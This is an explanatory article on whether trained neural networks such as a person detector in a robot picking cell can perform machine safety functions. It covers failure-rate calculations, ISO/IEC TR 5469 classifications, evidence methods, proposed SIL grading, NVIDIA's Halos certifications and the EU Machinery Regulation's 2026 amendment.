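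Suppose people enter twice an hour, and the network misses one entry in ten million in normal light but one in 1,000 when low sun shines through a roof window, for one hour of each 16-hour working day. In a hall without the window, it would miss 2 × 10⁻⁷ entries an hour, which is in the PL d range. In the hall with the window, it would miss an average of 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, which is too high even for PL a.

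PFH is an average, so a changing error rate doesn't by itself rule out a figure, but that figure depends on conditions in the hall as much as on the network. A relay may also fail more often in a hot cabinet, but its manufacturer can specify a temperature range and the integrator can check it with a thermometer. The integrator has no comparable instrument for checking whether the network handles the images in a particular hall well.

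Omron's argument shows that a detection rate can't serve as a probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH), but it doesn't support Omron's broader conclusion. Programming errors in conventional stop logic have no constant failure rate either, so ISO 13849-1 relies on development rules to address them. Whether a learned component can perform a safety function depends on whether developers can find an adequate substitute for those rules.

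Omron also argues that safety circuits detect faults by comparing redundant channels, and that this comparison fails if AI systems give different answers to the same input. This argument is weaker, because a network with fixed parameters and no deliberate randomness normally gives the same answer to the same image. The greater problem is that two copies of the network will both miss the dark sleeve, so comparing them won't reveal the error. *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024) recommends channels that differ in design for this reason.

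Suppose the integrator uses two different networks, and each misses one entry in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both networks miss one entry in a million, or 2 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, in the PL c range. If the second network misses 2% of the entries that the first misses, the rate rises to about 4 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, in the PL a range. A thermal camera would probably share fewer misses with the first network than a second network using the same images would, but the developer would have to measure this.

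### Technology classes and usage levels

The main guidance on learned components that perform a safety function is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that offers information but sets no binding requirements. It notes that established functional safety standards don't cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition.

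TR 5469 has an example classification with two scales. The usage level describes how closely the AI is connected with a safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example in the picking cell |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety system, which can make decisions automatically through it | A network that orders the protective stop |
| A2 | Works in the safety system without making such decisions | A network that checks the light curtain for dirt |
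| B1 | Helps only during development, and the resulting function can make automatic decisions | A tool that generates part of the stop program |
| B2 | Helps only during development, and the resulting function makes no automatic decisions | A tool that generates a diagnostic display |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A picking controller whose jams bring the operator to the bin |
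| D | Is outside the safety function and can't affect it, because of sufficient separation | A network that counts finished parts on a separate computer |

The examples for the cell are illustrative, but ISO and IEC's own example for level C is a technique that changes how often the safety system has to act. The picking controller does this by leaving more or fewer jams. Electrically separating the controller from the stop circuit is therefore not enough for level D if the controller's mistakes bring people into the cell.

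The technology class describes whether engineers know how to establish that a component is safe. They can develop and review a Class I component under existing functional safety standards. A Class II component also needs methods beyond those standards, which engineers can identify. For a Class III component, they know of no adequate methods. One component can contain parts from several classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

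| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | Existing functional safety methods | Existing methods plus additional requirements for the particular use | No adequate set of methods known in 2024 |
| Level D | Existing functional safety methods | Existing functional safety methods | Existing functional safety methods |

At levels A1 to C, the AI may learn only before it goes into use, while at level D it may also learn during use. An integrator who wants the picking controller to keep learning during use would therefore have to show that nothing it learns can affect the protective stop, including how often the operator needs the stop.

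This classification helps sort the software in a cell, but it doesn't show whether the person detector is good enough. The detector is at level A1, and its class depends on whether adequate methods exist for checking it, which is the point in dispute. The table also doesn't link the classes to performance levels, so an engineer can't use it to work out how much more evidence PL d requires than PL c.

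ISO and IEC are developing a three-part successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440. DIN's German project page for Part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, describes that part as requirements for use with the functional safety standards. The British notice of the proposal for Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, describes it as guidance. Part 3 will contain examples. The comment period for its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project entry, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. A committee draft can still change, so a buyer who sees 22440 in a brochure should ask which part and draft the supplier used.

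### Evidence for a person detector

TR 5469 is clear that better accuracy suggests better quality but generally isn't enough to establish safety. In conventional software, an engineer can compare the program with its specification. A trained network has no such specification for each aspect of its behaviour, because the choice of training data takes its place. The Bureau of Indian Standards' edition sets out four questions about the data, here applied to the picking cell:

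1. Does the data include every dangerous situation that the risk assessment identified, such as a hand in the bin or a technician kneeling behind it?
2. Do the test images cover all reasonable variations of each situation, including different gloves, sleeves and light?
3. Are there enough images of each variation, and are they diverse enough?
4. Does the result stay the same when something changes that a person would consider irrelevant, such as a slightly brighter lamp?

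Answering the second and third questions can require a very large number of tests. If the engineer considers six sleeve colours, five kinds of lighting, four postures, four bin levels and three degrees of dirt on the camera, there are 1,440 combinations. Testing 300 entries in each, without a miss, would take 432,000 entries and would only show that the network misses fewer than one entry in 100 in each combination. TR 5469 suggests combinatorial testing, a method from conventional software that can cover every pair of conditions with far fewer tests. This cell would need at least 30 scenes. But such a test wouldn't reveal a weakness that requires three conditions at once, such as a dark sleeve, low sun and a nearly empty bin.

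Labelling errors can cause a network to miss the operator and can also hide those misses in testing. If the people who mark the operator's position in the training images overlook forearms half hidden by the bin wall, the network learns to ignore such forearms. If the same people label the test images and repeat the mistake, the network's misses count as correct answers and the measured detection rate is too high. Having a separate team prepare the test data reduces this risk, as long as the team doesn't use the same labelling instructions.

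Developers also can't test a correction to a learned component in isolation, the way they usually can with protective measures in conventional software. If they add images of yellow gloves to the training data, for example, they have to repeat the tests for every dangerous situation.

Someone could also deceive the system deliberately. Researchers have shown that stickers on objects can cause image recognition to fail. TR 5469 advises developers to consider who could carry out such an attack and who would be harmed, and in some cases allows them to omit protection if the possible attackers and victims are the same people. An operator has little reason to hide their own hand from the system that protects it, but a colleague who wants fewer stops does have a reason to deceive it, so the integrator of the picking cell shouldn't rule out an attack.

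Together, these steps support the argument that the developer looked for errors systematically, much as reviews and module tests do for conventional software, but none of them produces a failure rate. Engineers have decades of experience with how well those reviews work, but far less with checks on training data. Most developers cannot obtain the six million test entries that would establish PL d directly.

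A more practical option is to keep the conventional stop and use the network at level C. In the earlier example, passers-by triggered the floor scanner 20 times an hour. Suppose the network recognises 19 of these 20 people early and slows the arm. Once a safety function has confirmed the lower speed, the scanner can switch to a smaller field, so the arm keeps working. If the network misses someone, the arm is still moving fast, the scanner keeps its large field, and the protective stop works as before. The network's errors reduce production time, and it doesn't need an established performance level.

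### Proposed grades for AI in safety functions

Some researchers have tried to give AI components a safety level despite these difficulties. Klüver and colleagues collected 44 requirements and properties, such as coding standards, predictable behaviour and the ability to explain results. Experts then drew up profiles for SIL 1, 2 and 3, which set how fully a system should meet each requirement, and a fourth profile for systems unsuitable for safety work. A developer enters values for a new system, and a program called a self-enforcing network identifies the profile they most resemble.

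The program is a small neural network, but its weights come directly from the experts' values instead of from training on data. Each weight w is the expert's value times a constant and a factor for the requirement's importance. With the developer's entries written as a, the program calculates a score for each profile:

score = Σ wa / (1 + |wa|).

It also calculates the distance between the entries and each profile. If the two methods disagree, the result is unclear. Klüver and colleagues tried four examples.

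| System | Result |
|---|---|
| Simple, predictable neural network that can explain its results | SIL 2 |
| Deep learning without explanations | Unsuitable |
| Deep learning with some ability to explain its results | SIL 1 by distance, unsuitable by score |
| Rule-based program | SIL 3 |

The simple network received SIL 2 even though its entry for hazard and risk analysis was zero, meaning that the requirement wasn't met at all. Because the method uses a weighted sum, good entries elsewhere again made up for a missing analysis that no safety engineer would leave out. The network in the example also resembles the self-enforcing network, so the method gave a favourable grade to its own kind of program.

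The results depend mostly on the experts' input. In the SIL 3 profile, the experts set the value for deep learning to zero because of the strict rules in IEC 61508, so a deep network can't fully match that profile. Klüver and colleagues acknowledge that a broader group of experts should choose and rate the requirements. The method could be a helpful checklist because it shows developers which requirements are unmet. But it uses no failure data, and resembling the SIL 2 profile doesn't show that a system fails as rarely as SIL 2 requires.

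They also describe an earlier proposal, AI-SIL, which determines how rigorous the development and evidence should be. It starts with the function's SIL and adjusts for how complex the inputs are and how unpredictable the outputs are. A detector that reads whole camera images would need more rigorous evidence than one that reads three temperature sensors. This seems a better use of a level because it doesn't imply that anyone has measured a failure rate. The developer first has to separate the AI from the conventional parts of the function, which also keeps the difficult part small.

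### What NVIDIA has certified and what it has announced

NVIDIA has launched Halos for Robotics, hardware and software for robots that work near people. The launch announcement contains several safety grades, which apply to different parts of the system.

| Part | NVIDIA's description | What the description covers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety processor inside the IGX Thor computer | SIL 3 capable | Hardware that can form part of a SIL 3 function |
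| Sensor connection | Safety protocol at SIL 2 | The transfer of sensor data |
| Halos Core operating system | Certified to automotive safety standards, in early access for robots | The software on which applications run |
| Outside-In Safety Blueprint | Open-source reference design with external cameras and AI perception | A starting point for developers |
| Human detection for Agility's humanoid robot Digit | Agility is incorporating the NVIDIA platform | A product in development |

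The grades in the first two rows don't measure how well a network detects people. "Capable" means that an engineer can use the processor in a SIL 3 function if the other parts and the development process are also good enough. A network that doesn't recognise a dark sleeve will still miss it on hardware that works perfectly.

Reliable hardware is still necessary, because a memory error could make even an excellent network fail to detect a person. NVIDIA's platform physically isolates the safety processor from the main computer and has more than 22,000 mechanisms for detecting faults. These features address random hardware failures, for which engineers already have established methods. A developer who buys the platform still has to do the harder work on the training data, the test scenes and the limits of use.

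NVIDIA says that two testing companies, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, have confirmed compliance for both vehicles and robots. A buyer should check which component each certificate names. The robotics middleware, for instance, is available but not yet for safety applications. The same caution applies to the Mantis arm, because its PL d object detection may or may not contain trained components.

NVIDIA also reports that it is the convenor for both IEC 61508 and TS 22440. It sells the computers on which learned safety functions would run, so it has a commercial interest in what those standards permit. Its engineers presumably also know the subject well, and standards committees depend on companies for expertise.

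### Fixed networks under the EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. It is disputed whether the requirement covers a network that was trained during development but does not change in use.

The word "evolving" suggests behaviour that changes over time, which favours excluding fixed networks. But the risk is a reason to include them, because the missed sleeve in the picking cell comes from the training data, and freezing the network preserves the error. TR 5469 supports including them on technical grounds, since it calls for additional evidence at levels A1 to C, where it permits only fixed networks.

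According to Social Europe, the EU's AI Act classifies an AI safety component as high-risk only if the product containing it needs a third-party assessment. If a fixed person detector doesn't need one, its manufacturer might be able to assess it alone, and the detector could also fall outside the new rules for high-risk AI in machinery. Most learned detectors on sale will probably be fixed, because continued learning would invalidate their tests. Reading the assessment requirement to exclude fixed detectors could therefore leave out most of the products the rules were meant for.

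### The 2026 amendment and its critics

Those new rules come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the amendment that removed machinery from the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk regime and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers given to it by law. The requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

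Lawmakers gave two main reasons: the two laws could overlap, and they wanted simpler rules suited to machinery. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a manufacturer should no longer need one assessment of an AI component under the AI Act and another of the whole machine under the Machinery Regulation. This would help the maker of a vision system that detects people, one of EUROGIP's examples. Social Europe reports that parts of the machinery industry had also lobbied for simpler compliance to make European companies more competitive.

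The change came late in the legislative process. According to the titles in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Commission's proposal covered only the AI Act and a law on aviation. The version that Parliament adopted on 16 June also amended the Machinery Regulation. KAN, the German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, describes the amendment in *Digital Omnibus on AI* as presented at short notice and long contentious.

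The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objects that workers may have to wait until 2028 for AI-specific safeguards, and that nobody yet knows how completely the Commission will transfer them. In its example in Social Europe, a forklift's AI-based emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system caused the failure. ETUC also argues that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate paperwork.

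The complaint about the delay applies only partly to machinery, because the same amendment postpones the AI Act's high-risk requirements for other products to 2 August 2028. If the Commission meets its deadline, moving machinery to its own law adds no further wait. The uncertainty about content is a stronger objection, because the delegated acts must "reflect" the relevant requirements, which leaves room for changes. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) lists the main requirements as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, quality management, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. The Commission's mandate doesn't include Article 26 of the AI Act, which sets duties for organisations that use high-risk AI. The European Parliament and the national governments in the Council can reject a delegated act within two months, or four if they extend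 the period. ETUC wants them to use that power if the protection is weaker.

ETUC also fears that lawmakers will narrow the term "safety component". The 2026 amendment has already rewritten the definition. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. In their explanation, lawmakers say that the provider determines the intended purpose, and that systems meant solely for automation or better performance don't fulfil a safety function. The forklift brake should still qualify, because its purpose is to prevent collisions.

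A supplier could try to avoid the rules by marketing a person detector as a way to reduce unnecessary stops. The second half of the definition should still cover the detector if the integrator relies on it for protection, because its failure would then endanger the operator. For the same reason, the picking controller could legally become a safety component if the buyer removed the light curtain and relied on the controller to avoid people.

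Until machinery has its own AI standards, the European Union lets manufacturers use harmonised standards developed under the AI Act to show that high-risk AI meets the corresponding machinery requirements. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objects that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't create one. The AI Act standards are also unfinished, so manufacturers can't rely on them yet. Lawmakers postponed the Act's requirements partly because of this delay.

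EUROGIP notes that the Machinery Regulation's general health and safety requirements apply in the meantime, so a manufacturer that sells a learned person detector in 2027 still has to show that it is safe. The lawyers Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing before the amendment was adopted, advise manufacturers to assess risks against current technical standards and, to limit their liability, to also consider the state of science and technology. For a person detector, that probably means consulting TR 5469 and the latest drafts of TS 22440, and having test results for every dangerous situation in the risk assessment.
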